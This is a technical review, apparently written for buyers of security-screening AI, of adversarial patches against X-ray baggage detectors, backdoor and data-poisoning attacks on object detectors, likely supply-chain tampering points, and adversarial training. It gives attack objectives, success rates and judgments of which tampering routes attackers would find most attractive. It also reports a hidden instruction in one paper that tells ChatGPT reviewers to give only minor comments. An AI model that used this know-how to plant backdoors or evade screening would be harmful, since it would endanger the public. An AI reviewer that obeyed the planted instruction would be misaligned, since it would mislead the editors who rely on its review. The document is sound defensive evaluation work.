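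Patches that hide people can also be relevant to gun detection, depending on the product's design. Some systems may first look for people and then search for a gun near each person. If the first step misses a person, the system never searches for a gun near them. A buyer can ask the vendor whether the gun search depends on a person detector, and if so, which one. If the detector is a public YOLO model, an attacker can download the same weights and has white-box access to that step.

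## Attacks on X-ray baggage detection

Ink barely shows in an X-ray image, so someone who wants to fool a baggage detector has to put objects in the bag that change the image. In 2023 a research team showed that such objects can make detectors fail, even when a real scanner produces the images. The team tested blades rather than guns and attacked its own detectors, not a vendor's. Nobody seems to have since published a comparable test of a vendor's detector, a multi-view scanner or a CT scanner.

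### How an X-ray image forms

A thin layer of material removes a fixed share of the X-rays that reach it. This share is *μ* times the layer's thickness, where *μ*, the attenuation coefficient, depends on the material's density and atomic composition and on the energy of the beam. Adding up many thin layers gives the attenuation law:

*I* = *I*₀ · exp(−*μx*)

*I*₀ is the intensity of the beam before it enters an object, *x* is the object's thickness and *I* is the intensity that reaches the sensor. If one centimetre of a material halves the beam's intensity, two centimetres reduce it to a quarter.

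When two objects lie in the same beam, their exponents add up, as Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *OneFocus*, explain:

*I* = *I*₀ · exp(−(*μ*₁*x*₁ + *μ*₂*x*₂))

If one object lets 50% of the beam through and the other 20%, the sensor receives 10%. This is why overlapping objects look translucent.

The law also explains why a printed pattern does not show up in the scan. A layer of ink a hundredth of a millimetre thick that weakens the beam about as much as water does would dim the image by roughly 0.02%, while a single step on a scale of 256 brightness levels is about 0.4%. The ink's colour is lost too, because the scanner assigns colours based on its estimate of the material. To make the tiny pixel changes that fool detectors in digital tests, an attacker would have to alter the image after the scan, for example on the cable to a separate detection computer. The site can protect against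 this as it would against any other conventional hacking.

Solid objects do show up in the X-ray image, but they give an attacker less freedom than printed patterns do. An added object can only darken the image, and its colour in the image must be one the scanner assigns to real materials. Clothes, chargers and shoes show through it. The bag may also enter the scanner at an angle the attacker didn't plan for.

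### The X-Adv attack

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, were, to their knowledge, the first to study physical attacks on detectors of prohibited items in X-ray images. They wrote the attacker's problem as follows:

minimise *M*[*f*(*R*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ, *a*)), *y*] over the design and position of *a*

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are the ordinary contents of the bag, *a* is the added object, *R* is the scanner that turns the bag into an image, and *M* measures how well the detector performs. As before, *f* is the detector and *y* is the correct answer. The main difference from the evasion objective for cameras is *R*. An attacker needs to know how changing the object would change the image, but a real scanner provides no gradient. The team therefore scanned samples of known thickness, fitted a formula to the results, and used it in place of the scanner in the calculations.

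The added objects took up about 2% of the image and did not work by shielding the prohibited item from the beam. The team ran both white-box and black-box tests. In the black-box tests, objects designed to fool one detector had to fool a different one.

In the simulations, the attacker also had the X-ray image of the packed bag, which a real attacker might not have. The software computed each set of objects and their positions for a specific batch of ten images. Each batch took a little over a minute on a single graphics card, so computing power would hardly limit an attacker.

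The team attacked four detectors. SSD and Faster R-CNN are general-purpose designs, while DOAM and LIM are designed specifically for X-ray images. The test images came from two public data sets, neither of which has a class for guns. OPIXray contains 8,885 images of five kinds of cutting tool, and HiXray contains 45,364 images from airport scanners, mostly of everyday items such as laptops, phones, batteries and liquids.

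Against DOAM on OPIXray, mAP fell from 74.0% to 23.1%. The table gives averages over all four detectors, calculated from the team's results.

| Condition in simulation | Average mAP on OPIXray | Average mAP on HiXray |
|---|---|---|
| No added objects | 71% | 65% |
| Added objects without optimisation | 62% | 56% |
| Objects computed on a different detector | 39% | 45% |
| Objects computed on the detector under test | 22% | 36% |

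The second row is the most useful control in the study. Adding unoptimised clutter of the same size lowered the detectors' scores by only about nine points, so most of the damage came from the optimisation. DOAM, a detector designed to find partly hidden items, lost six points to the unoptimised objects but 51 to the optimised ones, so a detector that copes with random clutter can evidently still fail when someone chooses the clutter to fool it.

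The averages combine classes with very different results. DOAM's AP for laptops in HiXray fell only from 97% to 95% under attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that the added objects were too small to matter beside such a large item. On OPIXray, DOAM's AP under attack ranged from 4% to 65% across classes.

Attacks may well transfer less easily to a vendor's unknown network than the third row suggests, because the four detectors tested probably share weaknesses. All four use the same public network, VGG-16, to extract features from the image, and all four started from weights trained on the same photographs. However, an attacker does not need the exact training data. Objects computed on HiXray, which has no knives, still cut DOAM's mAP on OPIXray's knives to 29%.

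### Why a fall in mAP is not the same as missed alarms

The main attack in the study was untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. If the detector labels a folding knife as scissors, mAP falls, but the alarm still sounds at a checkpoint that prohibits both. The attack also produced many false boxes with high confidence, any of which could raise an alarm.

Liu and colleagues also tested a targeted attack, which tries to make the detector treat everything as background. It caused 1,632 missed boxes at a confidence threshold of 0.8, compared with 1,274 for the untargeted attack. This makes it more dangerous at a checkpoint, even though it lowered mAP less, leaving DOAM at 38.8% rather than 23.1%. A buyer should therefore ask how many attacked bags raised no alarm at all.

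### Tests with a real scanner

For the physical test, the team made 16 objects that it had computed using a DOAM detector. It packed them with ordinary belongings and ran the bags through a type of commercial scanner common in stations and airports, which produced 80 attacked images. The team then tested three detectors trained on separate images from the laboratory.

| Condition | DOAM | Faster R-CNN | LIM |
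|---|---|---|---|
| No added objects | 91.4% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| Best placement found by the software | 33.2% | 24.7% | 29.5% |
| After small shifts and rotations | 51.0% | 57.4% | 51.4% |
| Random placement | 76.2% | 75.6% | 77.3% |

The first two rows show that the attack also works on a real scanner. DOAM's mAP at the best placement was only three points higher than in a simulation of the same 80 images. The other two rows show that the attack depends on precise placement. Small movements, like those that occur when someone lifts a bag onto a belt, restored between 18 and 33 points of mAP.

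With random placement, the detectors lost 15 to 20 points, but it is unclear how much of this loss the attack caused. The physical test had no control with unoptimised objects, and in the OPIXray simulations such objects lowered the scores of the same three detector designs by six to twelve points. The sample was also small. Even a simple detection rate near 50%, measured on 80 images, would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and these images were not independent because the same 16 objects appeared repeatedly.

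### Did the attack defeat a commercial system?

The abstract of Liu and colleagues' paper describes tests with "a commercial X-ray security inspection system". The scanner was commercial, but the team could not use the vendor's detection software and substituted a Faster R-CNN detector that it considered similar. The test therefore showed that the objects keep their effect when a commercial scanner forms the image, but not that any vendor's detector misses a knife. It doesn't support the broader claim in the paper's ethics statement, which includes "even commercial systems" among those that can be deceived.

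This should not reassure vendors much, because the experiment doesn't show whether their detectors were more or less robust than those in the study. The team reported its results and countermeasures to two X-ray inspection providers and an airport user, but published no results for the providers' products.

No human screener took part either. Liu and colleagues argue that a real attacker would still struggle to get a prohibited item through, because human inspectors also check the luggage. This may be true where a screener views every image, though nobody measured how often screeners notice the item or the added objects. The argument fails where screeners view only the images that trigger an alarm.

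### Countermeasures in the study

Three defences gave mixed results. For the simplest, data augmentation, the team pasted plain patches resembling the attack objects into half of the training images. This doubled DOAM's mAP under attack from 23.1% to 46.7% and hardly changed its score on ordinary images. With real scans, mAP under attack rose from 33.2% to 51.2%.

Adversarial training did better when the attacked examples came from X-Adv. An SSD detector trained this way reached 53.5% under attack, compared with 19.2% for the ordinary SSD. This is not directly comparable with the 46.7% for augmentation, because the experiments used different detectors. Training on conventional pixel attacks helped little, which matters when a vendor mentions "adversarial training" without naming the attack.

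In a physical test of adversarial training, the detector's mean average precision under attack was 59.2%, 20 points below its score on ordinary images. Its average precision for one class of knife was only 17.5%. The team used different objects for training and testing but made both sets by the same method. An attacker who knows about the defence would look for an attack that the training didn't cover, and these figures don't measure how well the detector would perform against one.

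The third defence was a separate classifier that sorts images into attacked and clean. The team trained it on an older attack and tested it on X-Adv, where its accuracy was between 57% and 77%. They concluded that it failed to generalise. But the area under its ROC curve, which measures how reliably attacked images score higher than clean ones, was at least 96.5% in every test, so the classifier seems to have ranked the images well but applied the wrong cut-off. An airport would need examples of the new attack to correct the cut-off, and it is unlikely to have them before the first attack.

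The researchers also released their scans as a public data set, XAD. It contains 4,537 ordinary training images and 210 test scenes, each scanned once without an attack and at four levels of attack severity. DOAM's mAP falls from 91.7% without an attack to 27.5% at the highest level. A vendor can use XAD as a cheap first test, but it covers only blades and one scanner model, and anyone can train on it. A good score is therefore weak evidence of resistance to a new attack.

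### Harmless lookalikes and false alarms

In an earlier study of false alarms, *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019) scanned harmless objects that resemble weapons in an X-ray image but had not been optimised against a model. Their detectors' false alarm rate rose from below 1% in ordinary tests to between 5% and 21% with these objects.

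Some of this increase may have occurred because the lookalike images came from a third manufacturer's scanner, and the detectors had not been trained on images from it. The same test set also contained real weapons with no attack applied. The detectors found only 41% to 86% of these, compared with at least 83% in the ordinary tests. The paper presents the 5% false alarm rate as promising, but the detector that achieved it found only 41% of the weapons. A more balanced detector found 81% and raised false alarms on 11.5% of the lookalikes.

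Such lookalikes seem an inefficient way to flood a checkpoint with false alarms, because most of them raised no alarm and each attempt needs another bag. Objects optimised to cause false alarms might do much better, since X-Adv accidentally produced false boxes with high confidence scores.

Even without an attack, changing the scanner can affect a detector's performance a little or a lot. When Gaus and colleagues trained detectors on images from a Smiths Detection scanner and tested them on images from a Nuctech scanner, the best mAP was 0.85, about the same as for detectors trained on Nuctech images. Detectors trained on Nuctech images also worked well on Smiths images. But *XSeg* (2026), which introduces a new X-ray data set, describes costly retraining when a model moves to a different scanner. A buyer therefore can't assume that test results from one scanner model apply to another, with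 or without an attacker.

### Newer detectors

Detectors have improved since X-Adv, but researchers mostly test them on harder ordinary images, such as more cluttered bags, deliberately hidden items and images from unfamiliar scanners. These tests are valuable because ordinary concealment is much easier than computing an attack. *STING-BEE* (2025), a study of a screening model that can describe images in words, criticises older data sets for lacking realistic smuggling scenarios. But hiding a knife under a laptop doesn't involve using the detector's weights, and a detector that finds the knife may still fail against an object optimised to fool it.

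*CRaFT-XDet* (Hossain, Mahin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed to recognise items regardless of the scanner and the surrounding clutter. The detector separates object features from background features, and a penalty in training discourages it from relying on the background. The paper reports an mAP of 0.939 on SIXray, the training data set, and 0.885 on OPIXray and 0.817 on HiXray without further training. The training objective includes a term for robustness to perturbations, and the paper cites X-Adv as a reason to want such robustness, but it reports no test against X-Adv or any other deliberate attack.

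The detector's theory does not fill this gap. It gives an upper bound on how much performance can drop in a new setting, and that bound grows as the new backgrounds differ more from those in training. An attacker can choose a background so different that the bound guarantees almost nothing.

There are also reasons to doubt the reported figures. SIXray has six classes, and it is hard to see how a detector trained on them could score 0.817 on HiXray's laptops, phones and liquids. The team approximated the "dual-energy" input from ordinary colour images. The results section also contains an instruction for reviewers who use ChatGPT to make only minor comments. A buyer should give little weight to this paper until someone else has reproduced its results.

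*OneFocus* is a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in words and can also mark items with boxes. Wen and colleagues trained it on 52,124 captioned images of 28 types of prohibited item. These included 3,000 artificial images that combined objects according to the attenuation law to create heavy overlap. The model answered 73% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 65% when trained without the artificial images. The team also tested it on a data set not used in training. The paper's main experiments include no deliberate attack. The questions labelled "misleading" have deceptive answer options, not images altered to fool the model.

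The model is also still weak at locating items, the task that matters most for an alarm. Its mAP for this was 32% on the team's own test images and 18.5% on PIDray, and the team acknowledges that it confuses overlapping items. Its design may also help an attacker, because the team started from a public model, Qwen2.5-VL, and retrained only the language part. As with a public YOLO model, this gives an attacker white-box access to the part that processes the image, though an attack computed this way might not work on a real scanner.

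### Multi-view and CT scanners

Many scanners take a second image from the side, which should make an attack harder. If the software checks each view separately and raises an alarm when either score reaches the threshold, the attacker has to suppress both scores. If errors in the two views were independent, an attack that succeeds in 60% of single views would defeat both only 36% of the time, but a false alarm rate of 5% per view would rise to 9.75% overall. A vendor may therefore prefer to combine the views into one score.

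Whether combining two views still helps under attack depends on how the software combines them. In the detector described by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Improved prohibited item detection in double-view X-ray images combined with YOLOv11*, a network sets the weight each view receives. In ordinary detection, it reached an mAP of 94.0%, three points more than with the top view alone. An attacker might be able to make the network give most of the weight to the view in which the attack works best.

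The largest two-view collections would not settle the question. *Dual-view X-ray Detection* (2024) introduced LDXray, with 146,997 pairs of images. *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used it to build a benchmark of eight tasks, such as counting partly hidden items and judging whether two objects touch or merely overlap. None of the tasks involves a deliberate attack, and the twelve object classes include phones, liquids and umbrellas but no guns or knives.

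A CT scanner measures X-ray attenuation along many lines through the bag, in different directions. Taking the logarithm of the attenuation law turns each measurement into a sum along its line, −ln(*I*/*I*₀) = *μ*₁*x*₁ + *μ*₂*x*₂ + …, and the scanner uses these sums to calculate *μ* for each small cell of the volume. Objects that overlap in a flat image then appear in separate places. This should make ordinary concealment harder, and an attack computed for flat images would probably not work unchanged. But someone with the weights of a network that analyses the volume could still use its gradients to search for objects it misclassifies.

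Published tests of CT software address problems other than adversarial attacks. *An Approach for Adaptive Automatic Threat Recognition Within 3D Computed Tomography Images* (Wang, Ismail and Breckon, 2020) reports a detection rate of about 90% with a false alarm rate below 20%. "Adaptive" in the title means that an operator can adjust the software to new threat materials, not that it resists an attacker who adapts.

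No one seems to have published a deliberate attack on a CT or multi-view baggage detector, successful or not. This is a problem for airports because the alarm-only approval for Smiths Detection's software applies to a CT scanner. Until someone publishes such a test, an airport using the software under that approval would have to get evidence of how well it resists attack from the vendor or from its own tests.

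## Poisoned training data and backdoored models

Poisoning corrupts a detector while the vendor is training it, so the product is already compromised when it reaches the site. An evasion attack happens later, when someone puts a bag on the belt or walks past the camera. Researchers have trained backdoored detectors that ignore an object when it carries a trigger chosen by the attacker. Most of these experiments used everyday photographs or road signs, and their results conflict on how much an attacker can achieve by tampering with training data alone.

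### What poisoning means

Suppose a vendor has a clean training set *D*, made up of images *x* with correct labels *y*, and an attacker slips in a small set *P* of their own. Training then looks for the weights *θ* that

minimise Σ *L*(*f*(*x*; *θ*), *y*), summed over every pair (*x*, *y*) in *D* and *P*

Training treats the attacker's examples the same way as the vendor's, so the detector learns from both. The attacker can also alter images already in the training set instead of adding new ones. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned images divided by the size of the training set.

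The crudest attack makes the detector worse at everything, for example by mislabelling many training images. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the victim may spot this from abnormal test errors, though only after paying for the training. This attack is therefore a way to delay a vendor rather than to get a weapon past a checkpoint. An attacker could instead try to make the detector miss every gun, but *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) points out that thorough testing would reveal a detector that fails on a whole class.

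A backdoor avoids this problem because the detector fails only when the trigger is present. The attacker wants two things at once:

*f*(*x*) ≈ *y* for ordinary images, and *f*(*T*(*x*)) ≈ *y*′ for images with the trigger

*T* adds the trigger to the scene, and *y*′ is the output the attacker wants, such as no box around a gun.

Attackers can plant a backdoor using training images with either wrong or correct labels. With wrong labels, the attacker might add the trigger to a picture of a gun and delete the gun's bounding box. A careful reviewer would notice the unlabelled gun. With correct labels, the attacker changes only the picture, so reviewers who check the labels find nothing wrong. This is harder, because the network can still learn to recognise the object from its normal features instead of the trigger. According to *CEPA* (2024), such attacks may need a high poisoning rate, or added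 noise that hides those features.

### Why a backdoored detector passes an accuracy test

An ordinary test is very unlikely to include the trigger. Suppose a buyer tests 1,000 bags with weapons in them, and the trigger turns up by chance in one bag in 100,000. The test has a 1% chance of including the trigger. If it does, the result is one extra miss, which looks like an ordinary error.

A backdoor can also slightly lower accuracy on ordinary images, but the buyer probably could not measure the difference. A detection rate of 90% measured on 1,000 weapons has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The buyer also has no clean copy of the same model for comparison.

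### The attacker's goals

In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) set out four goals for backdoors in object detectors. They trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on poisoned collections of everyday photographs, then pasted the trigger into test images. The table gives the range of success rates across four combinations of detector and data set. The last column shows what each goal would mean for a weapon detector.

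| Goal | Training images poisoned | Success rate | Effect at a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent an object at the trigger | 10% | 95–98% | False alarm |
| Change the class of one object near the trigger | 30% | 59–88% | No alarm if the new class is harmless; otherwise an alarm with the wrong name |
| Change the class of every object in the image | 30% | 47–76% | The same, but for everything in the bag |
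| Make an object vanish | 20% | 55–80% | No alarm |

Researchers still use these goals. *ODPure* (September 2026) lists misclassified, vanished and invented objects as the main backdoor effects. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an attack called Detector Collapse, in which one backdoor can cause all three effects across a whole scene.

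Attacks that make the detector miss an object matter most at a checkpoint. A misclassified object often still triggers an alarm, because many baggage detectors have few or no harmless classes. If the detector misses the object in a lane where screeners view only images that trigger an alarm, the bag goes through without anyone seeing its image.

A lower alarm threshold would not help much. Chan and colleagues counted an object as vanished when its confidence score dropped below 0.5. The average score was above 0.75 without the trigger, but the vanished objects averaged below 0.22 with it, and more than 80% of them scored below 0.15. An operator who set the threshold low enough to catch most of them would be overwhelmed by false alarms. On clean detectors, the same trigger hid fewer than 5% of objects, so it did not work simply by covering them.

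These attacks targeted people, the most common class in the photographs. When Chan and colleagues tried to make the detector miss sheep, a much rarer class, they poisoned only 1% of the images and the success rate was 37%. Guns are likely to be a rare class too, which limits how many examples an attacker can use.

### How far poisoned data alone can go

Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO got much weaker results when they tried one of the *BadDet* attacks on their own set of 1,456 pictures of cars, military trucks and tanks. They used the attack that changes the class of every object. With 30% of the training images poisoned, it succeeded at best 29% of the time on YOLOv3 and 39% on YOLOv10. With 40% poisoned, the best results were around 50%, but the F1 score on ordinary images fell from about 94% to between 62% and 77%, a loss that any serious test would reveal.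 The detectors also made many of the same mistakes without the trigger, so part of the apparent success was general damage to the detectors.

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found problems in how earlier researchers had measured the success of attacks, including those that change an object's class. When they repeated the *BadDet* version of this attack on COCO, a large public collection of photographs, the detectors reported the attacker's chosen class for over 99% of the objects. But the detectors also reported the correct class for 45% to 76% of the objects, depending on the model, and at a checkpoint that correct detection would still raise the alarm.

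They then tested attacks that make objects vanish. The simplest one only tampers with data: the attacker adds the trigger to some objects in the training images and deletes their boxes. *BadDet+*, the team's own attack, also changes the training program, so that it minimises

*L* + *λA*

Here *A* is a penalty that grows when the detector confidently recognises an object carrying the trigger, and *λ* is the penalty's weight. The table shows the share of road signs that the detectors missed when the trigger could appear anywhere on the sign during training. The team tested each detector on images with a pasted trigger and on photographs of real signs with a physical trigger.

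| Detector | Poisoned data only, pasted trigger | Poisoned data only, real signs | *BadDet+*, pasted trigger | *BadDet+*, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 1% | 89% | 63% |
| FCOS | 28% | 15% | 84% | 62% |
| YOLOv5 | 17% | 20% | 87% | 69% |
| DINO | 87% | 72% | 92% | 77% |

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to make a detector miss objects. Poisoning more of the data either made little difference or noticeably damaged the detector's ordinary performance. Poisoned data with correct labels was also weak. An existing attack of this kind made the detector miss only 32% to 38% of objects on COCO, and the team's improved version reached 55% to 80%.

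Their conclusion holds for three of the four detectors but not for DINO, a newer design based on transformers. Poisoned data alone hid 87% of the signs from DINO, while its mAP on ordinary images fell only from 59.3% to 56.0%. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a vendor uses can't count on such a result, but the vendor could still be vulnerable. Buyers should ask which family of detector a product uses, even if the vendor won't give further details.

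### An attack that changes only labels

In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) report a high success rate for an attacker with much less control, who can change labels but cannot edit or add images or alter the training program. The trigger is a spatial relation, already present in the photographs, between a person and an everyday object. The team found this relation in 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images (1.5%), deleted the person's label in those images, and trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 with default settings.

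The team tested the detectors on phone videos. With the relation present, both detectors failed to report the person in about 99% of frames across different distances, angles and light, and in 95% to 96% when the relation itself varied. When the same people appeared without the relation, the backdoor activated by mistake in less than 2% of frames on average. This control shows that the detectors could usually detect these people. On ordinary images, mAP at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5 changed by about 0.2 percentage points, far less than a buyer could measure.

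This is hard to reconcile with the weak results for YOLOv5 in *BadDet+*. The results may differ because a relation between two large objects gives the network more to learn from than a small mark on a road sign. Zhao and colleagues also attacked a single, very common class, while Dunnett and colleagues tried to hide objects of any class. The videos also show only a few people and objects, so thousands of frames are weaker evidence than they seem.

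The attacker can't add images, so the method works only if the relation already occurs often enough in the vendor's own data. The success rate levelled off only once at least 0.9% of the training images were poisoned. Even so, the study is a good reason to treat control over labels as a risk.

### Attacks that control the training

The attack in *BadDet+* poisoned half of the training images and requires someone who can change the training program. That could be an engineer at the vendor, a company that trains models for others, or anyone who publishes a ready-made model, but not an outsider who only uploads bad pictures to a public data set. Dunnett and colleagues argue that this is realistic because developers often outsource training or start from someone else's weights.

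*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker has even more control, as a malicious model provider who chooses the architecture, trains the detector and offers it for download. The researchers poisoned 70% of the training images to make the detector miss objects. A vendor would surely notice that much poisoning when looking through the data set, but wouldn't see the data if they downloaded only the finished weights.

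Control over training made the backdoor work in more situations. An older attack, BadNets, hid at least 97% of objects when the trigger appeared at the position used in training, but only 10% to 16% on average when it appeared elsewhere in the image. *DETOUR* varied the trigger's size, position and viewing angle during training, which raised the average over all positions to 91% and 99% for its two versions of the vanishing attack. On ordinary images, mAP fell by about one point or less, from 72.2%. These figures come from pictures of an object pasted into photographs, not from an object in front of a camera, though the paper calls the attack practical.

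### How many images an attacker needs

Poisoned images can be a tiny share of the whole training set but a much larger share of one class. Suppose a vendor trains on 100,000 images, of which 5,000 show guns, and an attacker poisons 100 of the gun images. That is 0.1% of the data but 2% of the gun class. A random sample of 500 images from the whole set would contain an average of 0.5 poisoned images, while a random sample of 500 gun images would contain an average of ten.

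Published poisoning rates also amount to a much larger share of this vendor's gun images, because they are percentages of the whole data set. The 1.5% in *CIS-BA* would be 1,500 images, or 30% of the gun images. The 20% that Chan and colleagues used to make a detector miss people would be 20,000 images, four times the number of gun images the vendor has. An attacker who alters only existing gun images can poison at most 5% of the data, and only by altering every one of them.

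It is unclear whether an attack's success depends more on the poisoned share of all images or the poisoned share of the target class. The experiments mostly report the share of all images, and they mostly attack common classes. 100 poisoned images might be a useful start for an attacker if the share of the class matters more, but they would achieve nothing if the detector needs to see thousands of examples of the trigger. A vendor who says "less than 0.1% of our data comes from outside" should therefore also give the share for each class of weapon.

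### Where someone could tamper with a screening model

Many people handle a screening model before it reaches a site. Tampering is more plausible at steps where someone could get access more easily and change more once they had it.

**Public data sets.** Tampering with public data is easy because anyone can publish a data set or upload an altered copy of an existing one. Liezenga and colleagues assume, probably rightly, that developers can't inspect large public collections by hand. Ordinary mistakes also make tampering harder to notice. *Augmentation Matters* (2025) deals with X-ray data in which some classes and boxes are already wrong, and in such data a missing box may not look suspicious. But the attacker can't know who will use the data, which detector they will train or how much other data they will add. Vendors with large collections of their own scans may use public images only for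 early experiments. A reliable backdoor in a commercial product therefore seems unlikely.

**Pretrained weights.** Few developers train a detector from scratch. They usually download weights trained on general photographs and fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on their own images. The publisher of the weights, or someone who takes over the publisher's account, has all the control that the attacks in *BadDet+* and *DETOUR* require.

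Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. Chan and colleagues took detectors trained on poisoned COCO images and fine-tuned them on a different, clean set of photographs. The attack that adds false objects still worked 92% to 94% of the time, and the one that hides people worked 51% to 63% of the time. The two attacks that change classes dropped to between 14% and 18%. However, both data sets contained people, and X-ray images of bags don't. A detector can't learn from public photographs what a pistol looks like in an X-ray image, so a backdoor planted in those photographs to hide people wouldn't hide a pistol in a bag. A more general backdoor in the part of the network that extracts features might carry over to an X-ray detector. Abbasi and colleagues describe such attacks on image classifiers.

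Some camera systems search for guns only near people they have already detected. The risk is more direct for these systems if the person detector is a downloaded model with little further training. Pretrained weights are therefore one of the more plausible routes for an attack on a school's system, and the vendor can easily say where the weights came from.

**Labelling contractors.** Drawing boxes around thousands of objects is slow, so a vendor may pay another company to do it. A dishonest worker at that company could delete or change labels, which is all that *CIS-BA* requires. In the invented data set above, a worker who labels a tenth of the gun images handles 500 of them, enough to poison 2% of the class. The worker would still need to follow a consistent rule and avoid having a colleague check the same images. This attack is plausible for someone with a motive, and more so if only one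 person labels each image.

**Merged threat images.** Some vendors told CASRA that they merge scans of weapons into scans of harmless bags. This can take little human work. In *STING-BEE*, the software that merged the images also outlined each threat automatically. Anyone who can alter the library of weapon scans or the merging program can affect many training images at once. If a vendor made 5,000 gun images by merging each of 200 gun scans into 25 different bags, four altered scans would produce 100 poisoned images. Outsiders would have to break in first, but an insider could do a lot of damage with few changes, and staff may never look at the merged images individually.

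**Images from customer sites.** Passengers and pupils can put things in front of the system every day without breaking into anything, but the vendor decides which images to keep and usually assigns the labels. Most of their poisoned images would therefore be correctly labelled, which is the hardest kind of poisoning to make work. To contribute 100 images, one person might have to go through the lane 100 times, and the vendor would have to keep every image. This route seems impractical for passengers. Staff have more influence if the vendor turns their decisions into labels. A screener who repeatedly clears real threats on screen could then teach the detector that they are harmless, although test items and rechecks might expose this.

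**Update files.** An attacker who can replace the model file can train a backdoored model and install it as a routine update, without poisoning the vendor's training data. The attacker could be an employee, a maintenance technician or an intruder on the vendor's update server. *CEPA* also mentions someone between vendor and customer as a possible source of poisoned data when a model is refined. Abbasi and colleagues note that changes to the weights may leave no sign in the training data, so even a perfect audit of the images would miss them. The attacker needs a serious break-in or inside access but could then reach every site that installs the update, so this is probably the most attractive step for a well-funded attacker.

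These judgements suggest that buyers should worry less about strangers who upload bad pictures and more about people and companies with access to labels, weights and updates. A vendor's promise that it "uses only its own images" doesn't cover where the initial weights came from, who drew the bounding boxes or who can send a new model to the site.

### What is missing for X-ray and gun detectors

No one seems to have published a poisoning experiment on an X-ray baggage detector or a gun detector. The closest example is *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), which covers image files whose transparency layer makes a person see one picture while the software processes another. It illustrates how someone might plant such files in the training data for luggage scanners, but discusses the danger only in general terms. A vendor could block this attack by converting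 every file to a format without a transparency layer before anyone labels it.

Baggage detectors learn from labelled images, like the detectors in these studies, so there is little reason to think they are immune. The studies' success rates may not apply to them, however, because a trigger that works in a photograph may not show up in an X-ray image.

A backdoor could nevertheless be easier to use than the evasion attacks on X-ray detectors. The objects in the X-Adv experiments lost much of their effect when they shifted slightly in the bag, because the team had to find a weakness in a detector it hadn't trained. Someone who controls the training can teach the detector to respond to the trigger in many positions, as *BadDet+* and *DETOUR* did with photographs. An airport therefore can't assume that jolts on the conveyor belt would protect it from a backdoor, even if they would disrupt many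 evasion attacks.

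## Defences against evasion and what each one guarantees

A vendor who says a product resists adversarial attacks may have trained the detector on attacked images, added software to detect suspicious patterns, or kept the model secret. Each measure helps against only some attacks. Only a certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee, and in published tests that guarantee covers a minority of objects when the attacker can put a pattern on the object itself. Nearly all of these tests used photographs of people and everyday objects, so a buyer of weapon detection software needs results from the vendor's own product.

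### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds an attack into the training process. Before each update of the weights *θ*, the software looks for the change *δ* that most confuses the current detector. It then adjusts the weights so that the detector copes better with the changed image:

minimise over *θ* the average, over training pairs (*x*, *y*), of max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*), where the maximum is over all allowed changes *δ*

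Adversarial training uses an evasion attack to find image changes that fool the detector, then trains the detector on the changed images in the ordinary way. The developer decides which changes the attack may make, such as tiny changes to every pixel or large changes within a small square. The detector learns to resist the changes that the attack finds, but there is no particular reason to expect it to resist changes outside the allowed set. Resistance isn't guaranteed even within the set, because the attack can miss the most damaging change.

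Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, combined two kinds of change to the training images. On about half of the objects, their software chose a square at a random position, divided it into 64 parts and made large changes to the 32 parts with the steepest gradients. It also changed pixel values across the whole image by at most 4 steps on the scale of 255. The square's position was random because the detector could otherwise learn to find a person by looking for a square that always sat in the same place.

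The team then attacked its detectors with full knowledge of the defence. One attack used the patch method of Thys and colleagues, and two used patterns that cover a person's clothes. The table gives a Faster R-CNN detector's average precision in detecting people.

| Training | No attack | Patch | First clothing pattern | Second clothing pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
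| Square patches only | Not given | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Tiny changes to the whole image only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Training on square patches alone did not help, even against a patch attack, possibly because the training limited how far each colour value could change, while the test patch could use any colour. Training on tiny changes worked better, although *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) points out that nobody can carry out such an attack in a real scene. Combining the two worked best by a wide margin. Li and colleagues also tried larger training patches, but the detector became less robust, perhaps because the patches destroyed too much of the object for it to learn from.

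A defence that works on one detector can fail on another. On FCOS, which has a different design, training on tiny changes made the detector easier to fool, lowering its score against the patch from 54% to 30%. PBCAT raised the score only from 54% to 58%. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT scored 57% against the second clothing pattern but only 17% against the first. The team did not test any detector from the YOLO family, which includes many camera-based gun detectors. PBCAT starts from a network that already has adversarial training, and none was available for YOLO.

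The results from photographs may not apply to X-ray images either, since training on tiny pixel changes helped little against X-Adv.

Adversarial training adds nothing to the detector's running time, because only the weights change. Training with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the earlier method, which uses only tiny changes to the image. PBCAT lowered average precision by 0.8 points on ordinary photographs of people. The drop could be larger for rare classes such as guns, so a buyer should ask for the detection rate and false alarm rate before and after training. The vendor should also name the attacks it used in training and provide the detection rate for an attack of a different kind. All these rates should be measured at the threshold in use, and average precision should not be substituted for them.

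### Finding and masking patches

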